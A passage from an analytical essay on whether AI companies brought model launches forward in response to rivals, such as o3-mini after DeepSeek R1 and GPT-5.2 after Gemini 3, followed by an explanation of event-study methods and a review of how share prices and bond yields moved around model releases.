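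ChatGPT in turn put pressure on Google. *Sam Altman declares 'Code Red' as Google's Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025) quotes Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, as saying that "in a different world" Google would probably have launched its chatbot "maybe a few months down the line". Google opened its chatbot, Bard, to the public in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT. Pichai may have meant a few months after November 2022, in which case Bard came out roughly when it would have anyway, or a few months after Bard's actual release, in which case Google launched it earlier than it otherwise would have. Either way, he was explaining nearly three years later why Google came second, which is weaker evidence than a schedule from 2022 would be.

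### o3-mini after DeepSeek R1

DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download, on 20 January 2025. A week later, as technology shares fell, Altman wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". OpenAI released o3-mini, a small and relatively cheap reasoning model, on 31 January (OpenAI, 2025). That day WIRED reported, citing sources, that OpenAI had brought the date forward because of R1, and SiliconANGLE repeated the claim.

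Two earlier statements weaken this account. In December 2024 OpenAI said that o3-mini could come out by the end of January, after outside researchers had tested it. On 17 January, three days before R1, Altman wrote that OpenAI had finalised a version, was starting the release process and would launch it in "~a couple of weeks", which would be about 31 January.

Before the launch, BGR's *Forget DeepSeek AI, When Is ChatGPT O3-Mini Coming Out?* used those two statements to predict that o3-mini would come out that Thursday or Friday, or the following week at the latest. It came out that Friday. According to *Reasoning in High Gear*, OpenAI said the model launched on its original schedule, and a spokesman said the end of January had always been the goal.

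This is the best prior schedule in the table because it is public, it dates from before the trigger, and Altman tied it to a finished model. R1 could still have moved the launch up by a few days, since "a couple of weeks" could have stretched into early February and WIRED's sources may have known of a later internal date. R1 might also have prevented a delay like the one o3 later had, but a delay was less likely because Altman had already announced a final version.

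There is better evidence that R1 changed the terms of the launch than that it changed the date. On Sunday 26 January, Altman said that ChatGPT Plus subscribers would get 100 o3-mini queries a day. At launch five days later, they got 150. Between those dates, share prices fell and interest in DeepSeek surged. OpenAI may have found more computing capacity than it expected, but both query limits are dated, and WIRED's report doesn't give an equivalent record for the launch date. *OpenAI releases o3-mini reasoning model following DeepSeek frenzy*, published by Axios, noted that OpenAI also gave free users access to a reasoning model for the first time. Altman had announced that on 23 January, three days after R1's release. He hadn't mentioned a free tier on 17 January, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether it was already planned.

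Altman may also have been talking about other products. Days after o3-mini, OpenAI launched deep research, a research tool for ChatGPT based on o3. It may well have come out early, but there is no published prior date to compare with its launch. OpenAI was also hurrying before DeepSeek released R1. According to the same WIRED report, it gave up some "experimental rigor" for speed with its first reasoning model, o1, which it launched four months before R1.

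### GPT-5.2 after Gemini 3

In early December 2025, Tom Warren of The Verge reported that OpenAI planned to launch GPT-5.2 on Tuesday 9 December as its first response to Gemini 3. According to Hall's *Next ChatGPT upgrade imminent following ‘code red’ declaration*, Warren's sources said the model was ready. TechRadar's *OpenAI races Gemini 3 to the top with GPT‑5.2 drop this week* reports that OpenAI had originally planned the launch for later in December. OpenAI launched the model on 11 December.

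If "later in December" means any day from the 12th to the 31st, the launch shift was between 1 and 20 days. The new date then slipped by two days. TechRadar had warned that problems such as overloaded servers or last-minute bugs could delay it. With ordinary delays of that size, nobody can distinguish a shift of one or two days from noise.

Hall also pointed out that OpenAI released GPT-5.1 three months after GPT-5, and GPT-5.2 less than a month after that. The shorter gap is weaker evidence of haste than it seemed at the time, because OpenAI's February and March 2026 models were only 28 days apart. The short gap in late 2025 may have been the start of a faster routine.

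Altman's "code red" memo of 1 December is more useful evidence. According to Goldman, Altman told staff in it that OpenAI would release a new reasoning model the following week and that the model beat Gemini 3 in internal tests. The model did launch that week, so OpenAI had settled on roughly this date by 1 December, and the staffing changes Altman ordered in the same memo cannot have moved it much. But the memo can't be used to measure whether Gemini 3 changed the launch date, because Gemini 3 had already come out on 18 November. That would require a plan from before then, and the reports of a later original date don't specify when OpenAI held that plan.

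Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told reporters that the code red "helps with the release of this model" but was not the reason for launching it that week. Kahn reported that she also said the company had worked on GPT-5.2 for many months and did not "turn around these models in just a week". Axios reported a broader claim by OpenAI executives, who said it would be incorrect to see the model as a response to Gemini 3 and also cited the long development time. That is a good argument against the idea that OpenAI built GPT-5.2 in response to Gemini 3, but a weak argument against the idea that it changed the launch date.

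Simo also had reasons to play down any rush. OpenAI faced several lawsuits and a lot of criticism for releasing models too quickly, and she was answering questions about that. The sources on the other side have interests too. According to *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo*, some employees had reportedly asked for a later launch to give them time to improve the model. Employees who lost that argument would be likely to tell a reporter that management had rushed the launch, though they might also be right.

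In the memo, Altman reportedly made image generation a priority because Google's image tools had become very popular, but OpenAI launched GPT-5.2 without a new image generator. This hints at the limits of what OpenAI could change in ten days. I think the launch date probably moved by between a few days and two weeks. Nothing in these reports suggests that GPT-5.2's capabilities existed any earlier because of Gemini 3.

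### Claude Opus 5 and the same-day launches of February 2026

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July 2026, eight days after Moonshot released Kimi K3. That is far too little time to train a frontier model, so Opus 5 must have been finished or nearly finished when Kimi K3 came out. No public evidence confirms that Anthropic had been holding it back, and the prior-schedule method can't provide any because no planned date for Opus 5 is public.

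Anthropic's past release schedule is a rough substitute. Its previous three Opus models came out 73, 70 and 42 days after their predecessors, an average of about 62 days. Opus 5 came out 57 days after Opus 4.8, about five days early by that standard, but this means very little because the earlier gaps differ by up to a month.

Anthropic's motive is less clear than the order of events suggests. Kimi K3 ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index when it came out, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*. Anthropic therefore still led Moonshot, but Kimi K3 threatened its cheaper Opus models. It performed about as well as Opus 4.8 and cost 35% less to run through the index's tests. That might be a reason to hurry Opus 5, but it is equally a reason to have planned a better Opus model months earlier.

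The launches of 5 February 2026 were even closer together. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released its programming model, GPT-5.3-Codex, within minutes of each other. TechCrunch reported that both companies had planned to launch at 10 a.m. Pacific time and that Anthropic moved its launch forward by 15 minutes. If so, this is the most precise launch shift anyone has reported, but it is too small to affect anything except headlines. One company may also have learned the other's date in advance and matched it, which could have shifted its launch by days or weeks. The planned times don't show whether this happened, because both companies could have set them afterwards.

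### Reactions that reporters don't look for

Reporters write about a changed launch date when they suspect a reaction to a rival, but rarely about a company that ignored its rival and kept to its schedule. After Altman promised in January 2025 to bring releases forward, the press covered the supposed acceleration of o3-mini. The full o3 was not released until April, and a headline saying that DeepSeek had not sped it up would be unusual.

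The pace of launches makes this worse, because a reporter who looks for a trigger will usually find one. On Segreto's figures for 2026, the six companies other than OpenAI together launched a flagship model about every 10.4 days. If OpenAI brings a launch forward for purely internal reasons, the chance that a rival has launched in the previous two weeks is about

$$1 - e^{-14/10.4} \approx 74\%,$$

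assuming that the launches are independent. A story about an accelerated launch can therefore be accurate about the change of date and wrong about its cause. The reporter's sources don't necessarily know the cause either. An engineer may know that the date moved and infer the reason from the news, like everyone else.

Still, a memo or a well-placed source can reveal that executives were worried about a particular rival and wanted to move sooner, which launch statistics can't show. The reports on ChatGPT and GPT-5.2 are decent evidence of this, but much weaker evidence of how far the dates moved. They also concern models that companies had already built or nearly built.

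The same method could in principle detect a speed-up in development. A researcher would need a dated plan for a model the company had not yet trained, including when training would start and how many chips it would use, and would compare that plan with what the company did after a rival's release. Lawsuits may eventually make some of these plans public.

To correct for the missing non-reactions, researchers could list every launch date that rival companies had publicly promised as of the day of each frontier release, then record when those launches took place. The list would include promises kept, promises missed and launches that came early, whether or not reporters had covered them. It would also show how late each company's launches usually are, which the simple subtraction leaves out. For vague promises such as "a couple of weeks", researchers would have to fix the range of dates in advance,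 because such phrases are easy to reinterpret once the model is out.

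## How a stock-market event study works

An event study uses share prices to estimate how much a piece of news changed a company's value. Investors set those prices and lose money if they misjudge what a release means for a company, whereas reports of changed schedules depend on what insiders tell journalists. In *Event Studies in Economics and Finance*, MacKinlay (1997) suggests that the first published event study was James Dolley's 1933 study of 95 stock splits. The price rose after 57 of the splits and fell after 26. Later researchers removed the effect of wider market movements, and the basic method has changed little since the late 1960s.

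A researcher can apply an event study to the company that launches a model or to a rival. For example, if Alphabet's shares fall when OpenAI launches a model, investors may think the model will hurt Google.

### From share price to abnormal return

The researcher first chooses the event date. According to *Event study methods in corporate governance studies* (2023), this is the day the market first learns the news, and the event window around it should be as short as possible. The window usually includes the next day because companies often make announcements after trading closes. MacKinlay's example covers 600 quarterly earnings announcements by the 30 companies in the Dow Jones index. Shares of companies with good news gained 0.97% more than expected on the announcement day and another 0.25% the day after.

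Next, the researcher works out how the share normally moves with the market, using an estimation window of perhaps 120 or 250 trading days. This ends before the event window begins, so that the release can't affect the estimate of normal behaviour. The researcher fits a straight line through the daily returns:

$$R_t = a + b\,R_{m,t} + \varepsilon_t .$$

$R_t$ is the share's return on day $t$ and $R_{m,t}$ is the market's. The slope $b$ (often called beta) is how much the share usually moves when the market moves by 1%, $a$ is the share's average return on a day when the market is flat, and $\varepsilon_t$ is the rest of the share's return that day.

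The abnormal return is the actual return minus the return that this line predicts, and the cumulative abnormal return adds up the abnormal returns over the event window:

$$AR_t = R_t - (a + b\,R_{m,t}), \qquad CAR = \sum_{t \in \text{window}} AR_t .$$

Suppose a rival's share has $a = 0.05\%$ and $b = 1.2$. The returns in this example are invented.

| Day | Market | Predicted return | Actual return | Abnormal return |
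|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the launch | +0.5% | +0.65% | +1.0% | +0.35% |
| Launch | −1.0% | −1.15% | −4.0% | −2.85% |
| After the launch | +0.8% | +1.01% | +0.2% | −0.81% |

The cumulative abnormal return is −3.31%. A newspaper would probably report the 4% fall on launch day as investors' reaction to the new model.

### How much of it is noise

Shares also move every day for reasons that have nothing to do with the market or the release. If the standard deviation of this unexplained movement is 1.8% a day, which is plausible for a large technology company, and the days are independent, then the standard error of a three-day total is

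$$1.8\% \times \sqrt{3} \approx 3.1\% .$$

To be significant at the usual 5% level, the total must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, or about 6.1%. The invented −3.31% is well short of that. For a company worth $3 trillion, a single release would have to change investors' valuation by about $180 billion to reach that threshold.

Averaging over many releases reduces the standard error. The stock-return study cited earlier lists 29 frontier releases. If their effects are independent, the standard error of the average is $3.1\%/\sqrt{29} \approx 0.58\%$, so an average effect of about 1.1% is enough for statistical significance. The next table gives the probability that a study detects a real effect.

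| True effect on the share | Chance of detecting it with one release | With 29 independent releases |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 41% |
| 2% | 10% | 93% |
| 3% | 16% | Over 99% |
| 6% | 49% | Over 99% |

A study of one release can therefore detect only a very large reaction. A study of 29 can detect a moderate average effect, but the average can hide large differences between releases. If half of the releases raise a rival's value by 3% and the other half lower it by 3%, the average is zero.

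### Private companies and short histories

OpenAI and Anthropic had no listed shares when they launched the models discussed so far. Researchers can study their investors' shares instead, such as Microsoft's for OpenAI and Amazon's for Anthropic, but a launch has a much smaller effect on those shares. Suppose an investor worth $3 trillion owns a quarter of a private AI company worth $500 billion. The stake is about 4% of the investor's value. If a successful launch makes the AI company worth 10% more, the investor's shares should rise by about 0.4%, which is less than a quarter of an ordinary day's noise.

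Futures contracts tied to the value of private companies are a more direct measure, but few people trade them. The last trade of the day may happen before the launch, so the reaction appears to come a day late. Thin trading also distorts the estimate of $b$. MacKinlay cites evidence that correcting for it raises $b$ by roughly 10 to 20% for thinly traded shares.

A newly listed company doesn't have enough share-price history to fill the usual estimation window. A 120-day window for Anthropic won't be full until about May 2027, and SpaceX had been public for only a few weeks when it released Grok 4.5. A researcher can instead assume that $a = 0$ and $b = 1$ and subtract the market's return from the company's, but MacKinlay recommends this only when nothing else is possible.

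### Overlapping windows, leaks and earnings

At the 2026 pace of one flagship launch every eight days, a three-trading-day window around a launch has about a 40% chance of containing another. In November 2025, Grok 4.1 came out on a Monday and Gemini 3 came out the next day, so their three-day windows share two days. No statistical method can separate investors' reactions to the two models using those two days alone.

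Longer windows overlap even more. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, examined US bond yields around 47 model releases, using windows that ran from 15 trading days before each release to 15 after. Around Gemini 3, such a window would also contain GPT-5.1, Grok 4.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. Björkegren handles this with a regression:

$$\Delta y_t = \mu + \sum_i \sum_{s=-15}^{15} \alpha_s\, \mathbf{1}[t = t_i + s] + \varepsilon_t .$$

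$\Delta y_t$ is the change in the yield on day $t$, $\mu$ is its normal daily change and $t_i$ is the date of release $i$. The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when day $t$ falls $s$ days after a release, or $|s|$ days before it if $s$ is negative, and 0 otherwise. A day that comes three days after one release and five days before another therefore helps to estimate both $\alpha_3$ and $\alpha_{-5}$. The regression assumes that the effects of different releases add up and that every release in a group has the same pattern of effects. These assumptions may be good enough for estimating an average effect, but the regression doesn't separate the effect of Grok 4.1 from that of Gemini 3.

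Leaks and previews blur the event date. Björkegren notes that a prediction market on the week of GPT-5's release began to move on 3 August 2025, four days before the launch. A three-day window would miss this. If investors already think that a release has probability $p$, and its full effect on a company's value is $V$, then the abnormal return on the day is only

$$AR = (1-p)\,V .$$

If investors are 80% sure of a launch beforehand, the share price moves by only a fifth of the full effect on launch day. Companies in MacKinlay's good-news group gained an average of 1.0% more than expected in the 20 trading days before they reported earnings, and 2.2% in total by the day after. So nearly half of the reaction may have come before the news.

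Researchers can widen the window to catch leaks, but each extra day adds noise. With a daily standard deviation of 1.8%, a 31-day window has a standard error of 10%, so a single release would have to move the share price by almost 20% to be distinguishable from noise. Some models, such as o3, have two launch dates. The announcement is the event date under the rule of using the day the market first learns the news, but investors may have learned more about the finished product when developers could use it.

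Earnings reports also make it harder to isolate the effect of a launch. Large US technology companies report results within the same few weeks each quarter, and at the 2026 pace AI companies launch several flagship models during each of these periods. For example, OpenAI released o3-mini on 31 January 2025. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had reported its quarterly results on the evening of 29 January, and its shares fell by about 6% the next day. A three-day window around the o3-mini release would include that fall. Researchers can exclude launches close to earnings reports, but that shrinks an already small sample.

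### Rivals' shares move together

A researcher might try to reduce the noise by averaging the abnormal returns of several rivals after the same release. This helps less than it seems to, because companies in the same industry move together even after the researcher has removed the effect of the wider market. A court ruling on copyright or a shortage of chips might move all of them. Kolari and Pynnönen, in *Event-Study Methodology*, give the variance of the average abnormal return of $n$ shares on the same day as

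$$\mathrm{Var}(\overline{AR}) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\bigl[1 + (n-1)\rho\bigr],$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of one share's abnormal return and $\rho$ is the average correlation between the shares. A test that ignores the correlation leaves out the part in square brackets and therefore makes the result look more significant than it is. With a correlation of only 0.05, a test that should raise a false alarm 5% of the time does so about 10% of the time with 10 shares and more than 40% of the time with 100.

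The correlation among a handful of large AI companies could easily be higher than that. Five rivals with a correlation of 0.3 provide about as much information as 2.3 independent companies, and the uncorrected test gives a false alarm about 19% of the time. Adding more companies cannot reduce the variance of the average below $\rho\sigma^2$. With a three-day standard error of 3.1%, the average reaction to one release therefore has to exceed about 3.4% to be detectable, however many rivals the researcher includes. Detecting a smaller reaction requires more releases.

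The usual remedy is to combine the rivals into a single portfolio and measure how much the portfolio normally moves. Kolari and Pynnönen instead divide the test statistic by a factor based on the average correlation.

Event windows that overlap on only some days are harder to handle, and ignoring the overlap overstates the sample size. For example, if a researcher studies Alphabet's shares after both Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3, the three-day windows have two days in common, and the two events contain about as much information as 1.2 independent ones. *Non-Parametric Statistic for Testing Cumulative Abnormal Stock Returns* (Pynnonen, 2022) corrects for the proportion of days that overlap. Its test also replaces returns with their ranks, because share prices make large moves more often than a normal distribution predicts.

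### When the model of normal returns is wrong

Researchers subtract a predicted "normal" return from the actual return. Economists disagree about which common factors drive share prices, so any model of normal returns is almost certainly wrong in some way. *Causal Inference in Financial Event Studies* (Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu, 2025) examines when these errors matter.

An error in the estimate of $b$ rarely matters for short windows if the events happen at random times. The market rises by about 0.05% on an average day, so if the estimate is wrong by 0.1, the predicted return is wrong by about 0.005%. The error is sometimes larger, but with random timing the larger errors mostly cancel out over many events.

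Errors accumulate over long windows. If the market returns 6% a year more than a safe investment, the same error in $b$ produces a bias of $0.1 \times 6\% \times 3 = 1.8\%$ over three years. Some merger studies report three-year effects of only a few per cent. Averaging over more events reduces noise but not this bias, because the error is in the same direction each time.

For AI companies, the missing factor may be the AI boom itself. Suppose that AI-related shares as a group return 40% a year more than the market, and that a researcher misses half of a company's exposure to them. The bias over a 31-day window is then

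$$0.5 \times 40\% \times \frac{31}{252} \approx 2.5\% .$$

These figures are invented, but a bias of that size would make an average release look good for the company even if no release had any effect. The term $a$ absorbs the bias only if the researcher includes it and the boom continues at the same pace as in the estimation window.

Event studies can also mislead when the timing of events isn't random. Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu simulated 500 companies, gave about a tenth of them an event that raised their shares by 3%, and left one of the two factors that drove returns out of the model. When events came at random times, the average error was less than 0.1 percentage points. But when events tended to fall on days when the missing factor was high, the standard method overstated the effect by 2.7 points, nearly doubling it. AI companies choose their own launch dates, and if they prefer to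 launch when investors are enthusiastic about AI, event studies of those launches will have the same problem. Björkegren's results can likewise be read as causal only if release dates are unrelated to everything else that moves bond yields.

### Synthetic control

Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu recommend a method called synthetic control, which doesn't require the researcher to know the factors. It builds a portfolio of other shares that moved like the affected shares before the event, and assumes that they would have continued to move alike without it. If $R_{s,t}$ is the average return of the affected companies on day $t$ and $R_{j,t}$ is the return of another company $j$, the estimated effect is

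$$\hat\tau_t = R_{s,t} - \sum_j \omega_j R_{j,t}.$$

The method chooses non-negative weights $\omega_j$ that minimize the sum of squared differences between the portfolio's returns and the affected companies' returns before the event. With enough earlier days and enough companies to choose from, the portfolio should have the same exposure to the factors as the affected companies, even if nobody can name those factors. The method still assumes that the companies' exposures stay the same.

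The most striking of the four applications concerns Timothy Geithner, whose nomination as US Treasury Secretary leaked on 21 November 2008, during the financial crisis. Banks connected to him appeared to gain between 1.9% and 3.0% over the following days compared with other financial companies. But their shares were much more sensitive to the market, with an average beta of 1.43 against 0.83, and the market rose by more than 6% on each of the first two days. When Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu built synthetic controls from all listed US companies, the estimates fell to between −0.3% and 0.4%, none statistically significant. Some of the effect remained when they used only financial companies as controls, so the choice of controls can matter as much as the method.

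When a company joins the S&P 500 index, its shares jump on announcement day, and every method produced nearly the same estimate of that jump. The shares also outperform the market over the 100 trading days before the announcement, which some economists attribute to investors guessing which companies will join. This earlier rise almost disappeared with synthetic methods, so a rise in an AI company's shares before a launch is not necessarily evidence of a leak. For 14,847 mergers, the methods' estimates were mostly within 0.1 percentage points of each other over three days but very different after a year.

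The last application tested the methods on long bidding contests for the same target, where the loser's outcome roughly approximates what would have happened to the winner without the merger. The standard models and basic synthetic control did badly against this benchmark. Only a variant of synthetic control that estimates hidden factors from the data came close. Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu conclude that for long windows, a natural comparison like this is far better than any model.

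*Does the market model provide a good counterfactual for event studies*, however, compares the methods on simulated data and on mergers and finds that synthetic methods don't improve on the traditional model. Coglianese and Fang (2026), in *An Evaluation of Difference-in-Differences Methods Using Placebo Event Studies*, ran more than 134,000 studies of events that never happened, using data on US states instead of shares. None of the 13 methods was best in every case, and they recommend that researchers run such placebo tests on their own data. For AI releases, this would be as easy as shuffling launch calendars, but the test would measure share reactions instead of the closeness between dates.

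Synthetic control assumes that the event doesn't affect the control companies, which is a problem for AI releases. The shares that best match Alphabet's are probably those of Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, and a new OpenAI model could affect all three. If it lowers Alphabet's shares by 3% and raises Microsoft's by 1%, a synthetic Alphabet that is half Microsoft makes the 3% fall look like 3.5%. Using the market index causes a milder version of this problem. If companies making up 30% of the index each fall by 3% because of a release, the index falls by 0.9%, and for a share with a beta of 1.2 the standard model treats 1.1 points of the 3% fall as normal.

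Synthetic control cannot remove the noise in a single company's share price either. Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu call that noise "insurmountable" and prefer to estimate average effects over many companies.

### What a valid study identifies

A share price reflects the profits investors expect a company to make, with distant profits counting for less. If a study has the right date, enough data and a good model of normal returns, the abnormal return measures how much the release changed those expectations, as a percentage of the company's value. It can also reflect a change in how risky investors think the company is. MacKinlay considers speed an advantage of the method, because prices react at once while direct measures of productivity may take months or years to show an effect. But those slower measures are the ones that would show a development speed-up.

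A rival's abnormal return can be the same whether or not it speeds up its research. Suppose a new OpenAI model reduces the expected profits of a rival worth $3 trillion by $60 billion. If the rival does nothing, its shares fall by 2%. If it instead spends an extra $30 billion on research, finishes its next model four months early and earns an extra $30 billion as a result, its shares also fall by 2%.

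An abnormal return of zero does not rule out a speed-up either. Investors may have expected the rival to speed up and already priced that into its shares. They may also not know about the response, because they must guess a rival's research plans from much the same public information as everyone else.

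## What share prices and bond yields did around model releases

Economists have only recently begun to study how markets react to AI releases. Most of the studies are about which companies investors expect to gain from AI, or whether investors expect AI to transform the economy. None so far was designed to measure how rivals behave, so they provide only indirect evidence of it.

### OpenAI and the big technology companies

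*Do OpenAI's Activities Affect Big Tech?* (Terada, 2025) comes closest to testing for rivalry. It estimates abnormal returns for Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft around OpenAI's product launches, investments in OpenAI, and other companies' decisions to build its technology into their products.

The release of ChatGPT had no statistically significant effect on any of the five. Terada infers that OpenAI strengthens the big companies' existing businesses more than it competes with them, but the result is weak evidence for that. With noise of 1.8% a day, a three-day study cannot distinguish a fall of less than about 6% from chance, so investors could have cut tens of billions of dollars from Alphabet's value without producing a significant result. Investors also knew little about ChatGPT's prospects at that point. *Three Strategic Bets on AI's Future*, by Cohen, Hage-Youssef and colleagues,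 reports that ChatGPT reached a million users in five days and 100 million monthly users in two months, long after a short event window would have closed.

Microsoft's investments in OpenAI, first $1 billion and later several billion more, also produced no clear share price reaction. Terada suggests that investors thought the expected benefits roughly matched the cost. A simpler explanation for the first investment is that it was small relative to Microsoft, which was worth about a trillion dollars in 2019. Even if OpenAI had doubled the money overnight, Microsoft's shares should have risen by only 0.1%.

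Terada did find significant gains for Microsoft when it added OpenAI's technology to its Bing search engine and Edge browser, and for Apple when it added the technology to iOS. Gains for OpenAI's partners don't rule out losses for its rivals. Bing competes with Google's search engine, so the integration that helped Microsoft may well have hurt Alphabet.

### Companies that move with AI

Other studies compare companies by how much they depend on AI. Chou, Chen and He, in *OpenAI's technological announcements*, found that Taiwanese "AI concept" shares did better than those of similar companies around OpenAI's announcements, and that the gap widened in longer windows. Investors may have needed time to absorb the news, but AI shares were rising faster than others for much of this period, which would widen the gap in longer windows even without the announcements.

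*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, by Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, measures dependence on AI more carefully. It uses data from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests on to more than 400 AI models. The data cover 380 trillion tokens between January 2024 and April 2026. The economists combined the weekly growth in tokens, spending and active users into one index of AI use. They then estimated how strongly each listed company's share price moves with the index, and sorted the companies into five groups by the strength of this link.

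In the five days around a frontier release, the most exposed group had share returns 1.7% higher than the least exposed. After the economists adjusted for other known patterns in share returns, such as recent winners continuing to win, the gap was 0.9% and significant only at the 10% level. Responses to releases they did not class as frontier were weaker.

Exposed companies also beat the least exposed in weeks without a frontier release, by 0.34%. After the same adjustment, the gap was 0.9% around releases and averaged about 0.53% over all weeks. So a frontier release seems to add around 0.4 percentage points to a gap that exists anyway.

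Exposure in this sense also differs from rivalry. Borri and colleagues found the most positive exposure in retail, which doesn't compete with OpenAI, and the most negative in health and non-durable goods. A company can be exposed because it sells models, supplies chips or uses AI to cut costs, and a new OpenAI model could hurt the model sellers while helping the others. The 1.7% is a difference between two groups, so it could come from gains in the top group or losses in the bottom one.

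To test for rivalry, a researcher would sort companies by how much of their profit comes from selling models that compete with the new one. Few listed companies earned much that way before 2026.

### DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

Few developers that mainly sell models were publicly listed when Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, but two Chinese ones, Zhipu AI and MiniMax, were. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, by Bank of Italy economist Marco Taboga, compares the market's moves around that release with those around R1 eighteen months earlier.

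| Share or index | DeepSeek R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | No data | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI | No data | −35.1% |
| OpenAI (futures) | No data | −5.0% |
| Anthropic (futures) | No data | −1.8% |

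The broad indices fell by almost the same amount after R1 and Kimi K3, but different companies lost the most. Taboga argues that R1 hurt Nvidia because it seemed to show that companies could build good models with far fewer chips. Kimi K3 was priced like other leading models, so for investors it mainly meant that one more company could supply them. Zhipu had the most direct reason to worry, because its GLM-5.2 had been the highest-scoring model with freely downloadable weights on the Artificial Analysis index. Alibaba also develops such models but has many other businesses, and its shares hardly moved.

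Taboga describes these figures as unadjusted returns and does not claim that the releases caused them. Companies were reporting earnings in both periods. In July 2026, investors were also revaluing semiconductor shares generally, and the war between the United States and Iran had escalated again. Because other news could have pushed prices up as well as down, he argues that the falls don't even set an upper limit on the releases' effect.

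The choice of window is another weakness. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January, but the window in the table starts on the 24th because that is when market commentators placed the reaction. Choosing the days on which prices moved guarantees that a study will find a reaction.

A crude way to identify unusually large moves is to assume that each US share normally moves one for one with the Nasdaq 100. On that assumption, Nvidia fell 14 percentage points more than expected in the one trading day between the 24 and 27 January closes, far outside its usual range. Alphabet fell 3.4 points more than expected over two trading days in July 2026, but ordinary noise over two days is about $1.8\% \times \sqrt{2} \approx 2.5\%$, so this could easily be chance. Meta's excess fall was even smaller.

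Zhipu and MiniMax probably have much more volatile shares than Alphabet. Even if their noise is 5% a day, though, Zhipu's fall is about five times the normal two-day movement and MiniMax's about 2.4 times. Zhipu's loss is the clearest sign in any of these studies that investors thought a release had damaged a direct competitor, but it involves only one company and one release, in a week full of other news.

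### Long-term bond yields

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) studies government bonds because they have no direct connection with AI companies. A bond's yield is the annual return an investor gets from buying it at today's price and holding it until it matures, so yields fall when prices rise. A share can rise because investors expect the company to earn more, but a government bond makes fixed payments, so changes in its price mostly reflect how much investors value money paid in the future.

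Expectations about AI could affect bond yields in two main ways, and both should raise yields after inflation. People have less reason to save if they expect AI to make them much richer or to kill them, so governments would have to offer higher yields to find lenders.

In a July 2026 version of their study, Andrews and Farboodi examined 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI released a major model. At some maturities, yields on US government bonds fell by more than 10 basis points on average (a basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point) and stayed lower for about six weeks. Much of the fall came before the release, possibly because of leaks. MIT Sloan's summary of an earlier version incorrectly reported that bond prices fell, but prices rise when yields fall.

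To test whether the falls were due to chance, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random trading days, with the same number of days in each calendar year as the real releases. Within 15 trading days on either side of a release, the falls were statistically significant for bonds with maturities of five years or more. After a correction for testing many bonds at once, a result this extreme would occur about 4% of the time if releases had no effect. With 30 days on either side, that figure rose to 13%.

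They also split the releases by how forecasts changed on Metaculus, a website where people predict future events. The typical forecast of when general AI would arrive moved earlier around 17 releases and later around the other 13. Yields fell significantly only around the 17 releases where it moved earlier.

Forecasters can move their dates because they learn that a company was further ahead than they had thought, so these results are not clear evidence that those 17 releases sped up AI development. A model that would have existed anyway can bring a forecast forward just by becoming public.

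The size of the effect is also puzzling. Using their simplest economic model, Andrews and Farboodi calculate that the average release lowered either expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or the annual probability of an extreme outcome, such as human extinction or an end to scarcity, by 0.098 points. Thirty such releases would lower expected growth by about 1.5 points or the annual probability by about 2.9 points. It's hard to believe that investors cut their growth forecasts by that much in response to ChatGPT and its successors.

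Andrews and Farboodi discuss several other explanations. AI profits may go to wealthy households, which save more and buy more bonds, or AI may improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. They can't distinguish between these explanations with their data.

### Open and closed models

All 30 releases were closed models, which customers can use only through the developer or its partners. Björkegren also covered open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, for a total of 23 open and 24 closed releases. Long-term yields fell by about 10 basis points around the median closed release and rose by about 10 around the median open one. The net effect of all 47 was roughly zero.

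Björkegren's regression gives larger estimates. Fifteen trading days after the release, the 30-year yield was 17.6 basis points lower for closed models and 12.8 higher for open ones. The closed-model estimate is significant at the 5% level, and the open-model estimate falls just short. He suggests that investors may expect the gains from open models to go to different people, or that open models may lead more companies to borrow and invest.

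Andrews and Farboodi found that yields fell mainly around releases that moved forecasts earlier, but Björkegren found no consistent difference when he split his releases in the same way, by the model's score, or by its distance from the frontier. Andrews and Farboodi report similar results after adding Meta and DeepSeek, whose main models were open. Björkegren's sample also includes Alibaba, Mistral, and the open models of Google and OpenAI, which may explain why the two studies disagree.

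There is a further reason to doubt that open and closed releases really have opposite effects. The sample covers only about 700 trading days, and 47 windows of 31 days each add up to 1,457 days, so an average day falls inside two windows at once. The regression has to divide the total change in yields between a steady trend and the two kinds of release:

$$\Delta Y = T\hat\mu + 23\,\hat A_{\text{open}} + 24\,\hat A_{\text{closed}},$$

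where $\Delta Y$ is the change in the yield over the whole sample, $T$ is the number of trading days, $\hat\mu$ is the estimated daily trend, and $\hat A$ is the estimated total effect of one release. If the estimate for closed releases is strongly negative, at least one of the other terms must be higher to compensate. The rise around open releases is therefore not an independent finding.

Taken literally, the estimates imply that closed releases lowered the 30-year yield by $24 \times 17.6 = 422$ basis points in less than three years, while open releases raised it by $23 \times 12.8 = 294$. The yield stayed between about 3.5% and 5.1% over that period. Björkegren makes a similar point about the earlier version of Andrews and Farboodi's study, which implied that releases in 2023 and 2024 lowered long-term yields by 1.5 percentage points in total.

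### Whether release dates are random

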